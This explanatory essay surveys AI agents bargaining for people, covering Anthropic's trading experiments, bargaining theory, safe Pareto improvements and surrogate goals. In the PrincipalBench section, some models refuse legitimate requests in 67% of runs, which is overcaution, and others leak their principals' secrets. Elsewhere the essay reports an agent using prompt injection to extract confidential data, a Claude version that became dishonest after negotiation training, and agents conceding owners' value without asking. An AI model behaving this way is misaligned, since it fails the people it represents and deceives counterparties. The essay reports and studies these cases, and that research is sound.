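Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. The averages were 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. People with Opus were slightly more satisfied, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also asked everyone to rank the four markets by what they had bought and sold in each. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

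The survey was small and could have missed a moderate preference, because at least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus before the standard test could rule out chance. People were also ranking whole sets of goods, and whether they got the lamp they wanted may matter more to them than $2.50 on the price. Still, they could compare the markets side by side, whereas a real customer who receives $38 for a bicycle never learns that another agent would have got $65.

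Participants' instructions affected the results less than the model did. Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, and others told them to start with very low offers. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions received about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. After adjusting for those prices, Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions for sellers. It found none for buyers either.

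Anthropic tested its own models on staff who had volunteered, were spending money they had been given, and would meet their trading partners at work. It also has a commercial interest in the result, because it charges more for Opus than for Haiku. Because the models were randomly assigned, the experiment is good evidence that the difference between them is real, but the size of that difference could change considerably among strangers or with agents from competing developers.

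### Swapping books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), published on 24 September, is a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books, haggled and arranged swaps on a trading floor. According to Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön* ("AI will negotiate your salary"), 201 people took part.

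Participants also ranked ten books, which allowed Anthropic to check how well each agent understood its owner's taste. Agents and their owners preferred the same book in 61% of the 45 possible pairs, or about 27 pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would have given 50%, and the agents were still wrong about many of the choices they might face.

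Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, this is mainly a failure of control. An agent can negotiate flawlessly and still buy a book its owner doesn't want. A longer interview would probably help, but it would take some of the effort that people hope to save by delegating.

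Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected the results more than the instructions did. According to Colliander, telling agents to be ruthless instead of cooperative changed the outcome by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching from Haiku to Opus changed it six times as much. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reports that the ruthless agents did slightly better, while cooperative ones sometimes accepted a less suitable book so that everybody would get one. Some owners would approve, but an agent that does this without asking is giving away something that belongs to its owner.

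### Why some good deals must fail

Suppose that agents knew their owners' wishes perfectly. Some worthwhile deals would still fail, because neither side knows the other's reservation price and both have a reason to hide their own. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983. Their theorem is about one seller with one item and one buyer. Each knows what the item is worth to them, and knows only the range and the probabilities of the other's value. The two values are independent, and the ranges overlap, so that neither side can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. Under these conditions, no bargaining rule can achieve all of the following:

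- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Each party does best by acting on its true value, provided the other does too.
- Nobody expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to put in money.

The theorem covers informal haggling as well as formal auctions. Whatever strategies two agents settle on, a neutral program could take the two parties' true values and play those strategies for them. The parties could therefore reach any result of haggling by reporting their values truthfully to some such program, so it is enough to prove the theorem for these programs.

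Suppose a buyer and a seller each value an item somewhere between 0 and 1, independently and with every value equally likely. The buyer values it more in half of all pairings, and in those pairings the difference averages 1/3. A rule under which the item is sold in exactly those pairings would therefore create an average gain of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 per pairing.

Under this perfect rule, a buyer with value v trades with probability v, the chance that the seller's value is lower. A buyer who pretended to have a slightly lower value would get the same terms as a buyer who really had that value, but would enjoy the item slightly more each time they got it. To keep buyers honest, the rule has to leave each one at least that much better off than the buyer just below them. Adding up these differences from 0 to v gives v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same reasoning gives sellers an average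 of 1/6. Honest trading therefore requires leaving the two sides with 1/3 in total, twice as much as the trades create, and somebody else would have to pay the difference.

The way to balance the books is to give up the least valuable trades. Suppose the item changes hands only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least t. Then, per pairing,

value created = (1 − t)²(1 + 2t) ÷ 6

value needed to keep both sides honest = (1 − t)³ ÷ 3

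In a simple case, the buyer's and seller's valuations of an item are private and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and their agents trade only when the buyer's valuation is higher by at least t. The average gain from trade is then (1 − t)²(1 + 2t)/6, and the two sides must together keep an average of (1 − t)³/3 for truthful reporting to be in their interest. The gain covers that amount only if 1 + 2t is at least 2(1 − t), which means that t must be at least 1/4. At exactly 1/4, both equal 9/64. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rule achieves a higher average gain in this case, so the best attainable result is about 84% of the 1/6 that would be gained if every worthwhile trade took place. The share of pairings that end in a trade drops further, from 50% to 28%, but the lost trades are the ones that would have created the least value.

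A simple procedure can reach this limit. Both sides submit sealed offers, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, also in 1983, found an equilibrium of this game in which a buyer with value v offers ⅔v + 1/12 and a seller with value c asks for ⅔c + 1/4. If the item is worth 0.6 to the buyer and 0.4 to the seller, the buyer offers 0.48 and the seller asks for 0.52. They don't trade, although each agent has done the best it could for its principal given how the other behaves.

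More capable agents cannot remove this loss, because the theorem already assumes perfect agents. A platform that knew each seller's minimum price and each buyer's maximum could match every worthwhile pair, and Anthropic was in that position after the Project Deal interviews. But once sellers realised how the platform used their answers, they would have a reason to overstate their minimum, which would move the problem from the negotiation to the interview.

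Changing the conditions of the theorem helps more. When many people trade the same kind of item, each has less influence on the price and the loss shrinks, as long as the sellers' agents do not coordinate their prices. If everyone knows that even the most reluctant seller and the least interested buyer would gain from a trade, a fixed price between their values is enough to secure the trade.

### Staying loyal to one side

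An agent that told the truth about its principal's limit would avoid failed deals, but it would also let the other side take the entire gain. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduced PrincipalBench, which tests whether agents protect the person they represent while talking to someone else. Each of its 75 items has a briefing from the principal and a counterparty, played by another language model, that probes, flatters or invents deadlines over several turns. The items cover six types of failure. In the following examples, most of them adapted from the paper, a seller is asking $15,000 for a used car but would secretly accept $12,000.

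| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Leakage | The agent reveals the $12,000 minimum when the buyer asks for it |
| Capitulation | The agent accepts $11,500 because the buyer threatens to leave |
| Posture | The agent mentions that the seller seems eager |
| Authoring | The agent writes a listing that includes the secret minimum |
| Moderation | The agent names someone else who expected confidentiality, such as a witness |
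| Sanity | The agent refuses to summarise the seller's own notes for the seller |

The last type is included because an agent that refused everything would never leak. Li and Shi ran 13 models on a core of 36 items, under three sets of instructions. A program searched the conversations for leaked facts, and two language models judged whether the agent had failed its principal. Nine of the 13 models failed in fewer than 20% of runs. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, and GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in between 54% and 75%. The last three would have ranked as the most loyal on leaks alone, since they leaked in only 3% of runs, but they refused legitimate requests in 67%.

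The paper's first remedy is to add seven rules to the agent's instructions. Among other things, the agent should treat the counterparty as a stranger, treat their credentials and deadlines as bargaining tactics, and never make a public offer at the principal's private limit. It should also decline questions without describing what it is withholding, because "I can't share their medical history" reveals that there is something to hide.

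The benefit of these rules is less clear than the summary figures suggest. Li and Shi report that the rules hold Claude Sonnet to a failure rate of 19.4%, but this figure also includes the runs without the rules. Measured separately, Sonnet failed 19% of the time without the rules and 22% with them. Qwen3-32B's failure rate fell from 25% to 12%, but the rules had no reliable effect across the nine better models, and the three models that refused too often did worse with them.

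A smaller addition, a label on each message identifying who the agent was talking to, had a larger effect. With the rules in place but no labels, agents mistook their own principal for the adversary in 9 of 12 conversations designed to test for this error. With the labels, they did so in 3.

The second remedy trains a small model to imitate a larger one that has the rules in its instructions. This reduced failures from 47.8 to 39.2 out of 108 according to one judge, and from 42.6 to 41.4 according to the other. The second drop is indistinguishable from chance.

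Li and Shi conclude that methods like theirs can reduce leaks only by increasing excessive refusals, and vice versa. They tried five ways to avoid this trade-off, including reinforcement learning and more training data, and all failed. Those failures are weak evidence for what they call a structural limit, and they report that their own label reduced refusals without bringing the leaks back.

Li works at Pine AI, whose agent negotiates bills and handles complaints by phone, so the company benefits if customers come to see loyalty as a separate skill to look for. Li and Shi acknowledge that a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 ran the experiments and wrote the text under their direction. No human played a counterparty, and they expect that people would be harder to resist.

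### How hard to press a weaker counterparty

An agent's loyalty to its principal doesn't settle how much it may take from someone else who has a worse agent. The case of values between 0 and 1 shows that the answer depends on how the stronger side uses its advantage. Suppose the seller has the better agent. That agent could name one price and refuse to move, and the best such price for a seller who values the item at c is (1 + c)/2. Or it could find out what the item is worth to the buyer, perhaps because the buyer's agent leaks it, and charge almost exactly that.

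| Way of bargaining | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule when both values stay private | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 |
| Seller's agent makes a final offer | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| Seller's agent knows the buyer's value | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |

The final offer reduces the buyer's gain by more than it raises the seller's, so even someone who cares only about the total has a reason to object to it. When the seller knows the buyer's value, every worthwhile trade takes place and the total is as high as it can be, but the buyer gains nothing. Exploiting a buyer's agent that leaks this value is therefore the best outcome in the table by the sum of the two gains, but the worst by their product, the measure that Xu and colleagues' approach implies. Their measure needs a meaningful zero, which exists here because each side gets zero if there is no deal.

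An agent has good reasons to bargain hard even when the counterparty is weak. If it holds back, it gives its principal's money to a stranger without permission, and the principal may be the poorer of the two. It also can't easily tell who is weak, and if agents reliably went easy on weak counterparties, others would learn to pretend to be weak.

The best argument for restraint is that many people may not notice when their agent does badly, as the Project Deal survey suggests, and so would not switch to a better one. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, cited by NDTV Profit, expects agents could help people who cannot afford a professional negotiator, but could also add to the advantages of the wealthy if the best systems remain expensive. Asking strong agents to be gentle may not do much about this, since in both of Anthropic's experiments the model mattered more than the instructions.

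People seem to agree more easily on which methods are off limits than on what a fair price is. Keeping a reservation price secret is ordinary bargaining, but inventing a rival bidder is a lie, and tricking the other agent into revealing its secrets is an attack. NDTV Profit reports that during more than 180,000 negotiations Vaccaro ran between AI agents, one agent tried to extract confidential information with a prompt injection, which is text designed to make another model follow an outsider's commands.

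Making agents more honest may make them worse at trading, though. Li and Shi quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that training an earlier version in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents had contributed to dishonest behaviour. Without that training, the new version was more honest, but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

Lawyers have long dealt with this conflict. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to the other side, but a claim about what the client would accept ordinarily doesn't count as a statement of material fact. Colliander, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how to represent a client loyally without treating the other party unfairly. NDTV Profit adds that the company is considering signed documents that prove what an agent's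 user has authorised, and is working out how often agents should check with their users.

Bank of New York Mellon and Microsoft have already tried a version with human approval. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* describes how their agents negotiated the price of a US Treasury trade within preset limits, after which people approved it. But both firms employ professionals who can compare the price with those in a large public market, and someone selling a used bicycle has much less information. Approval would probably have stopped the purchase of the second snowboard, but a seller who saw only an offer of $38 might well have accepted it.

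## Two agents with different ideas of a fair split

If Ana and Ben both knew that she would sell her bicycle for $40 or more and that he would pay up to $70, they would avoid the failures that come from private valuations. They would still have to agree on a price, and a higher price is better for Ana and worse for Ben. In a *bargaining problem* like this one, several outcomes are better for both sides than no agreement, but the sides rank them differently. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the principals have conflicting preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, everyone can see which outcome counts as cooperation.

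Symmetric bargaining problems are easy to solve in principle. If one outcome gives Ana 3 and Ben 1, and another gives Ana 1 and Ben 3, they can choose between the two by tossing a coin that both can see. Stastny and colleagues point out that every impartial measure of welfare, one that ignores who gets which payoff, supports the coin toss. Asymmetric problems have no solution this obvious.

### Two fair timetables for one heat pump

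Suppose Ana and Ben share a heat pump that can follow an evening or a daytime timetable, and it starts only if their AI agents both request the same one. Ana works all day, so the evening timetable suits her very well, but it helps Ben little. The daytime timetable is moderately good for both.

| | Ben's agent: evening | Ben's agent: daytime |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent: evening** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
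| **Ana's agent: daytime** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both agreements are equilibria, since an agent that switches alone leaves both flats cold. However, three reasonable measures of welfare favor three different arrangements. The evening timetable has a higher sum of payoffs than the daytime timetable (5 against 4), but the daytime timetable has the higher minimum (2 against 1). The product of the payoffs is 4 for either, and alternating between them raises it to 4.5, since Ana then averages 3 and Ben 1.5.

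Now suppose the developer of Ana's agent built it to maximise the sum of the two payoffs, and the developer of Ben's built it to maximise the smaller payoff. Each agent cooperates with any partner that follows the same principle and punishes any partner that doesn't. On the first day, Ana's agent requests evening, Ben's requests daytime, and the pump stays off. Each agent treats the other's request as a breach. Each agent's harshest punishment is to keep making its own request, which limits Ben to at most 1 and Ana to at most 2. Both agents therefore repeat their requests as punishment, and both people get 0 every day.

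Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. It has limits, because some equilibria have no reasonable principle supporting them. In their example, one equilibrium gives the two players 15 and 10, and another gives them 1 and 11. No impartial measure of welfare favours the second, which has a lower total, a wider gap and a lower minimum. Principals who insist on impartiality can rule out outcomes like that, but they can still disagree about the timetable.

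### Agents that learned apart

Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning agents run into this problem by training pairs of them in four simple games. Two of the games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single obvious form of cooperation. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Both therefore do best if each collects only coins of its own colour.

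The other two games are asymmetric bargaining problems. One is a repeated matching game like the choice of timetable. The other is a new version of the Coin Game, with a "cooperation coin" that the players must collect together and a "disagreement coin" that only the player of the same colour can collect. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest combined payoff, but one player benefits more from it. A fairer arrangement lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a disagreement coin without retaliation.

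The researchers used two learning algorithms. With LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), each agent accounts for how its behaviour will affect what the other learns. LOLA does not take a measure of welfare as an input. With amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat), an agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen measure of welfare and another that punishes, and it switches to the punishment policy when it detects defection.

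The researchers compared pairs of agents that had trained together with pairs that had trained separately. They scored each pair by whichever relevant measure of welfare rated it highest, so a low score meant the pair had done badly on all of them. In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they had learned the same idea of welfare, and much worse if they had learned different ones.

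amTFT failed in different ways in the two bargaining games. In the matching game, it did not treat a mismatch as defection, since neither agent profits from one, but it had no way to resolve the mismatch. In the new Coin Game, it misclassified some attempts at a fairer split as defection and punished them. The LOLA results for that game are less informative, because most agents learned roughly egalitarian behaviour, and those the researchers classed as utilitarian differed only slightly.

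### The price of being flexible

To remedy this, Stastny and colleagues propose a *norm-adaptive* policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. They gave amTFT a list of acceptable measures of welfare instead of one. The agent starts with one measure and checks whether a partner's unexpected move fits another. If it does, the agent picks again from its own list. It punishes only behaviour it still classes as defection.

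This significantly improved results in both bargaining games when at least one agent was norm-adaptive. In the matching game, pairs failed to coordinate only if their lists had nothing in common. But the researchers wrote the lists and the switching rule by hand, and they assumed that each agent knew the other's payoffs. Two companies that train negotiating agents separately would rarely have that information.

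A flexible agent is also easy to exploit. If Ana's agent accepts either timetable and Ben's accepts only daytime, they end up with daytime. The table below shows the outcome of each combination, excluding the first few days, when the agents are still searching for a match. If both are flexible, each timetable is equally likely.

| | Ben's agent: accepts either | Ben's agent: daytime only |
|---|---|---|
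| **Ana's agent: accepts either** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Ana's agent: evening only** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each principal would like their own agent to be rigid and the other's to be flexible, but both lose if both agents are rigid. This is a game of Chicken. When agents can be flexible, the principals disagree about how to design them rather than about the timetable.

Stastny and colleagues also show that good design cannot entirely remove this trade-off. Suppose that two agents that maximise the sum of payoffs are in equilibrium with each other, and so are two agents that maximise the smaller payoff. If Ana's agent maximises the sum and Ben's maximises the smaller payoff, Ana can get at most 2. If she could get more, she would gain by using her sum-maximising agent when both agents were supposed to maximise the smaller payoff, so that pair would not be in equilibrium. By the same reasoning, Ben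 can get at most 1. At best, then, Ana gets 2 and Ben gets 1, which is worse for Ben than the daytime timetable and no better for Ana.

### Agreeing on fairness is not enough

Suppose Ana and Ben settle the argument and both choose agents that maximise the product, which means alternating between timetables. Ana's agent has learned to start with evening and Ben's with daytime. Each would do perfectly with a copy of itself, but together they request different timetables every day. This is the *equilibrium selection problem*. Several equilibria may satisfy the same idea of welfare, and agents that have learned different ones can fail completely when they meet.

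The *prior selection problem* is about what agents believe before they have any evidence. Suppose Ben may own an electric heater that makes doing without the pump worth 1.5 to him. If he does, he will refuse the evening timetable, which gives him only 1. Ana's agent can't see whether he has one. If it insists on evening, Ana gets 4 when Ben has no heater and gives way, and 0 when he has one and refuses. If it concedes, she gets 2. Insisting gets her more on average if the chance of a heater is below one half.

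Ana's agent puts that chance at 20%. Ben's agent trained on homes where most people own heaters, so it assumes that Ana's agent expects Ben to own one. Ben has no heater, but his agent holds out for daytime because it expects Ana's to concede. Ana's agent insists on evening, and both people get 0. Both agents reasoned correctly from their initial beliefs. Game theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming a common prior, which means that everyone starts with the same probabilities. But developers who train their agents separately have no reason to arrive at one.

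The principals could agree on these details before they deploy their agents. A company may be willing to do this with a competitor even if it would not let a shared agent negotiate for both. No advance agreement will cover every situation, so agents also need some protection for when they fail to coordinate.

### Making conflict harmless

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, propose such a protection. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a joint change to the agents' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, however the agents would have played. Its main purpose is to make the outcome less harmful when the agents make incompatible demands, and it doesn't settle who should get what.

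In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil beneath it. Each country's parliament is a principal, and it appoints a commission of people to act as its agent. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and it can do either with or without an army. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

| | Bobbesia: demand, army | Bobbesia: refrain, army | Bobbesia: demand, no army | Bobbesia: refrain, no army |
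|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. Both commissions will therefore raise armies, which leaves the four cells in the top left, a game of Chicken. Each country would like to demand while the other refrains, but if both demand, they fight a devastating war.

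The parliaments now give their commissions two instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, which leaves only the four cells in the bottom right. Both must also treat the outcome in which they both demand the desert as worth −3 to each country, although it is really worth 1. A parliament could enforce this by paying its commission according to the artificial values. The commissions then face the same numbers as in the old game, so they should demand or refrain just as they would have with armies.

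| Commissions' choices | Result with armies | Result under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only difference for the countries is that a clash of demands no longer means war. The parliaments don't need to know how likely a clash is. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commission would demand the desert with probability 1/4, so without the change war would break out in one case out of 16. The change would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. It would make no difference if the commissions would never clash.

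The artificial penalty is needed even though the ban on armies already prevents war. Without it, both commissions would always demand the desert, and each country would get 1. If Aliceland's parliament expected its commission to win the desert outright under the original arrangement, it would refuse the agreement, because it would get 1 instead of 2. The penalty keeps each side's bargaining position as it was, so even a parliament sure of winning loses nothing by agreeing.

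### What has to be true

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about how the agents play. The first is that agents never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that agents play two games in the same way if, once those options are removed, the games differ only in their labels and in the scale of each side's payoffs. To show that both assumptions can hold at once, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine agents that cross out the inferior options and then look up how to play the remaining game in a book, where games that differ only in labels and scale share a page.

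The second assumption is easier to doubt. Thomas Schelling argued that people often coordinate on *focal points*, options that stand out because of their names or context, and these can differ between games with identical payoffs. A commission might be bolder without an army simply because the situation feels less dangerous. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the description of a game should include any context that matters. This preserves the theory, but principals must still find out what matters to their agents.

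Principals must also be able to rely on each other's instructions. If Aliceland disarms and Bobbesia does not, Aliceland gets −5. Each parliament therefore tells its commission to play the new game if the other parliament's instruction matches its own, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. A parliament that cheats then gets 0 at best, because its commission has to refrain to avoid war. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any safe Pareto improvement can be an equilibrium between principals who use such instructions, provided that the default gives each at least what it could secure against an opponent determined to hurt it. They suggest writing the instructions as contracts that refer to each other, or as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that anyone can inspect.

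Some instructions are easier to check than others. Bobbesia can see whether Aliceland has raised an army, but it can't easily see whether Aliceland's commission treats a harmless clash as a disaster. If Aliceland secretly tells its commission that a clash is worth 1, the commission will always demand the desert, and Bobbesia's commission, which still fears a clash, will give way if it works out what Aliceland has done. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) therefore studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments principals can verify after the game.

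### Objections to leaving the outcome open

Even principals who can sign binding agreements often can't simply agree on a split, such as giving each country 1 in the desert game and dismissing the commissions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain why in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. Each side may expect to do better than the proposed split if the agents play, and it has a reason to claim so even if it doesn't believe it. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this disagreement because it is at least as good for each side as the default, whatever either side expects.

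Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a similar objection based on symmetry: the countries in the desert game might expect the symmetric equilibrium, work out its average payoff and agree on something better. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that they chose a symmetric game only for simplicity and that in many games nobody can say which equilibrium to expect. Their reply is convincing for the two timetables, where the natural candidates favour different people. It matters less for principals who have good records of how their agents have behaved, since they can estimate the default. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) extends the idea to principals who do have expectations about the default. Their agents "renegotiate" by replacing any wasteful result their original programs would produce with one that is better for both.

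Some safe Pareto improvements need only one principal to change its agent's instructions. A principal with this power could instead commit to its own favourite outcome, but Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that other people may resist such pressure, out of a sense of fairness or to build a reputation for not giving in, and would have no reason to resist a change that doesn't harm them. This depends on the other side recognising that the change is harmless, which may be hard when the agents are complex.

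The solution to the desert game also requires that the existing options include a harmless version of the conflict, such as making demands without an army. For games that lack one, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a *token game*, in which the agents choose between symbols and the principals commit in advance to what each combination will mean. Ana and Ben could use one if their agents choose a timetable once for the whole winter. The agents would still treat a mismatch as worth 0, but if one occurred, the pump would alternate between the timetables, giving Ana 3 and Ben 1.5. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that this can fail when winning is valuable because of the danger. In the story behind Chicken, drivers win admiration because they risk a crash, so they would win none by choosing between symbols.

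Ana and Ben would still have to choose what happens after a mismatch. Alternating, evening and daytime are all better than a cold winter, but Ana prefers evening and Ben prefers daytime. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*, and it is another bargaining problem. The choice only matters when a mismatch occurs, so the stakes are lower if mismatches are rare. If they are common, the principals face nearly the same disagreement as before.

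### Selling the cost of a crash

Sauerberg and Oesterheld add payments to token games, including payments to outsiders. In one version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 if both dare and crash, and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. The payoffs therefore total 6 in every outcome except the crash, where they total −18. The agents play this game with symbols, and the principals always choose a real outcome worth 6 in total. If the symbols show a crash, the principals pay 24 to an investor and end up with the −9 each that the agents expected.

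The principals sell the right to this payment before the game. If the investor thinks each agent will dare with probability 1/6, as in the mixed equilibrium, the chance of a crash is 1/36 and the right is worth 24/36, or 2/3. Each principal keeps half of the price, 1/3, whatever happens. Because this adds the same amount to every outcome, it doesn't change the agents' incentives. If the investor's estimate is right, the principals' expected total rises from 5⅓ to 6.

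The scheme works only if principals can easily make large payments and selling the right doesn't change how the agents play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest hiding the price until after the game, since it could reveal what an outsider expects the agents to do. The investor, not the principals, needs to estimate the chance of a crash.

They also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. When principals could pay each other or commit to destroying some of their own payoff, safe Pareto improvements were more common and larger than with earlier methods. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to choose, because the principals could divide the gains in many ways. As with Sourbut and colleagues' random games, these frequencies may be quite different in real negotiations.

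### Threats against a language model

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested a special case of this idea on language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). In their example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless a business owner, Bob, leaves a market. Bob gives his agent a *surrogate goal*, which makes it care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the rival spending it on the adverts. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success as before. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing.

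Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They measured whether a model with the surrogate goal gave in to the second as often as the unmodified model gave in to the first. They tried three main methods:

- A prompt explained the surrogate goal and told the model to adopt it.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples of the desired responses.
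- A three-step procedure used separate conversations to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat and respond to the translation.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely. The three-step procedure was nearly as close, and the simple prompt was much less so. The three-step procedure is designed so that the model making the decision sees only an ordinary threat, which is an advantage because the model can't learn that the threat is harmless and become bolder. If detection and translation are accurate, the second assumption about how agents play holds automatically.

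The researchers also used 1,216 scenarios without a threat to test whether the methods changed how the models responded to burning money in general. The three-step procedure changed the probability of preventing a fire by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The change was about 9 points with fine-tuning and more than 10 with the simple prompt when the model answered without reasoning first. These side effects matter because they could lead an agent to waste its principal's money on stopping strangers from burning their own.

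The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old, and newer ones may follow the simple prompt better. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step procedure produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake very salty bread, as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to add instructions against this. The agents could only give in or refuse. If Bob's agent could also answer negative adverts with positive ones, it would be unclear what the equivalent response to burning money should be.

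No agent played the rival in these experiments, so they don't show whether a surrogate goal would divert real threats. A rival has to believe that Bob's agent cares about burnt money, and even then it has no reason to prefer that harmless threat to a harmful one if both work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making Bob's agent slightly less likely to give in to the harmful threat. But if a rival ignored the surrogate goal, this change could make the agent refuse a harmful threat when giving in would have been better for Bob.

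If agents could inspect each other's code, they could verify each other's commitments. This transparency could also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. DiGiovanni warns in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that people or AI systems might lock in commitments that rule out a safe Pareto improvement before anyone proposes one. For example, two agents could each irrevocably commit to demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

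## A personal agent whose choices affect bystanders

In the cases so far, every principal had an agent in the game, but many decisions that people hand to software involve only one agent. Singh's *Engineering Ethical Multiagent Systems* gives the example of Frank, who is visiting his aunt Hope in New York and has promised to share his location with his mother, Grace. An agent on his phone decides who can see where he is and whom he is with. Sharing with everyone would please Frank, who enjoys posting and being noticed. Sharing only with Grace would reassure her that he is safe, and sharing with no one would protect the privacy that Hope values.

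Hope has few ways to influence this decision. She cannot instruct Frank's agent, and she cannot pay for silence, because she usually learns about a post afterwards, if at all. Ana could answer Ben's full heat with full heat the next morning, but Hope may never get to make a decision that matters as much to Frank. She can complain or stop inviting him, but that affects the agent's choice only if someone designed the agent to take it into account. *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Woodgate, 2025) also calls such dilemmas "one-to-many". Only Frank's agent moves, so there is no equilibrium to look for, and the outcome depends on the rule the agent follows.

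### Three rules and one table

The invented numbers below show how good each option is for the three people. They also cover a fourth option, sharing with the friends Frank and Hope have in common, including Grace.

| Frank's agent shares with | Frank | Grace | Hope | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Common friends | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Grace only | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
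| No one | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

An agent that puts its owner first shares with everyone, while one that maximises the sum shares with common friends. Maximin, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous, puts the worst-off person first, so an agent that follows it shares only with Grace. None of these agents chooses Hope's favourite option, because it leaves Grace with nothing.

The owner-first rule needs only Frank's numbers. The sum and maximin rules compare his pleasure with Hope's privacy, so somebody has to supply her numbers too. If Hope doubled all of hers, common friends and Grace only would tie with a sum of 13, so the exaggeration would help her. Under maximin it would hurt her, because she would appear to be doing well enough already and the agent would switch from Grace only to common friends.

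### How one agent weighs its owner against a bystander

*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presents an agent designed to make this choice. In its version, Frank meets his uncle Harold in Times Square, and Harold has forbidden him to share Harold's location publicly.

The agent keeps three kinds of information. The first is the context: the place, the people present and what they are doing. The second is the norms that apply, including who owes what to whom and when. For example, Frank must keep Grace informed whenever he is away from home. The agent may break a norm, but it takes the likely sanction into account. The third is what each person wants and how they rank their values in each context. At a maths olympiad, for example, Frank puts pleasure and recognition above privacy.

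To choose an action, the agent scores each option on each person's values. It then calculates a loss for each option on each value, from 0 for the option that serves the value best to the value's full weight for the option that serves it worst. In Times Square, Harold's privacy has a weight of 4, Frank's pleasure and recognition have 2 each, and every other value has 1.

| Option | Frank's losses | Harold's loss | Total | Largest single loss | Score |
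|---|---|---|---|---|---|
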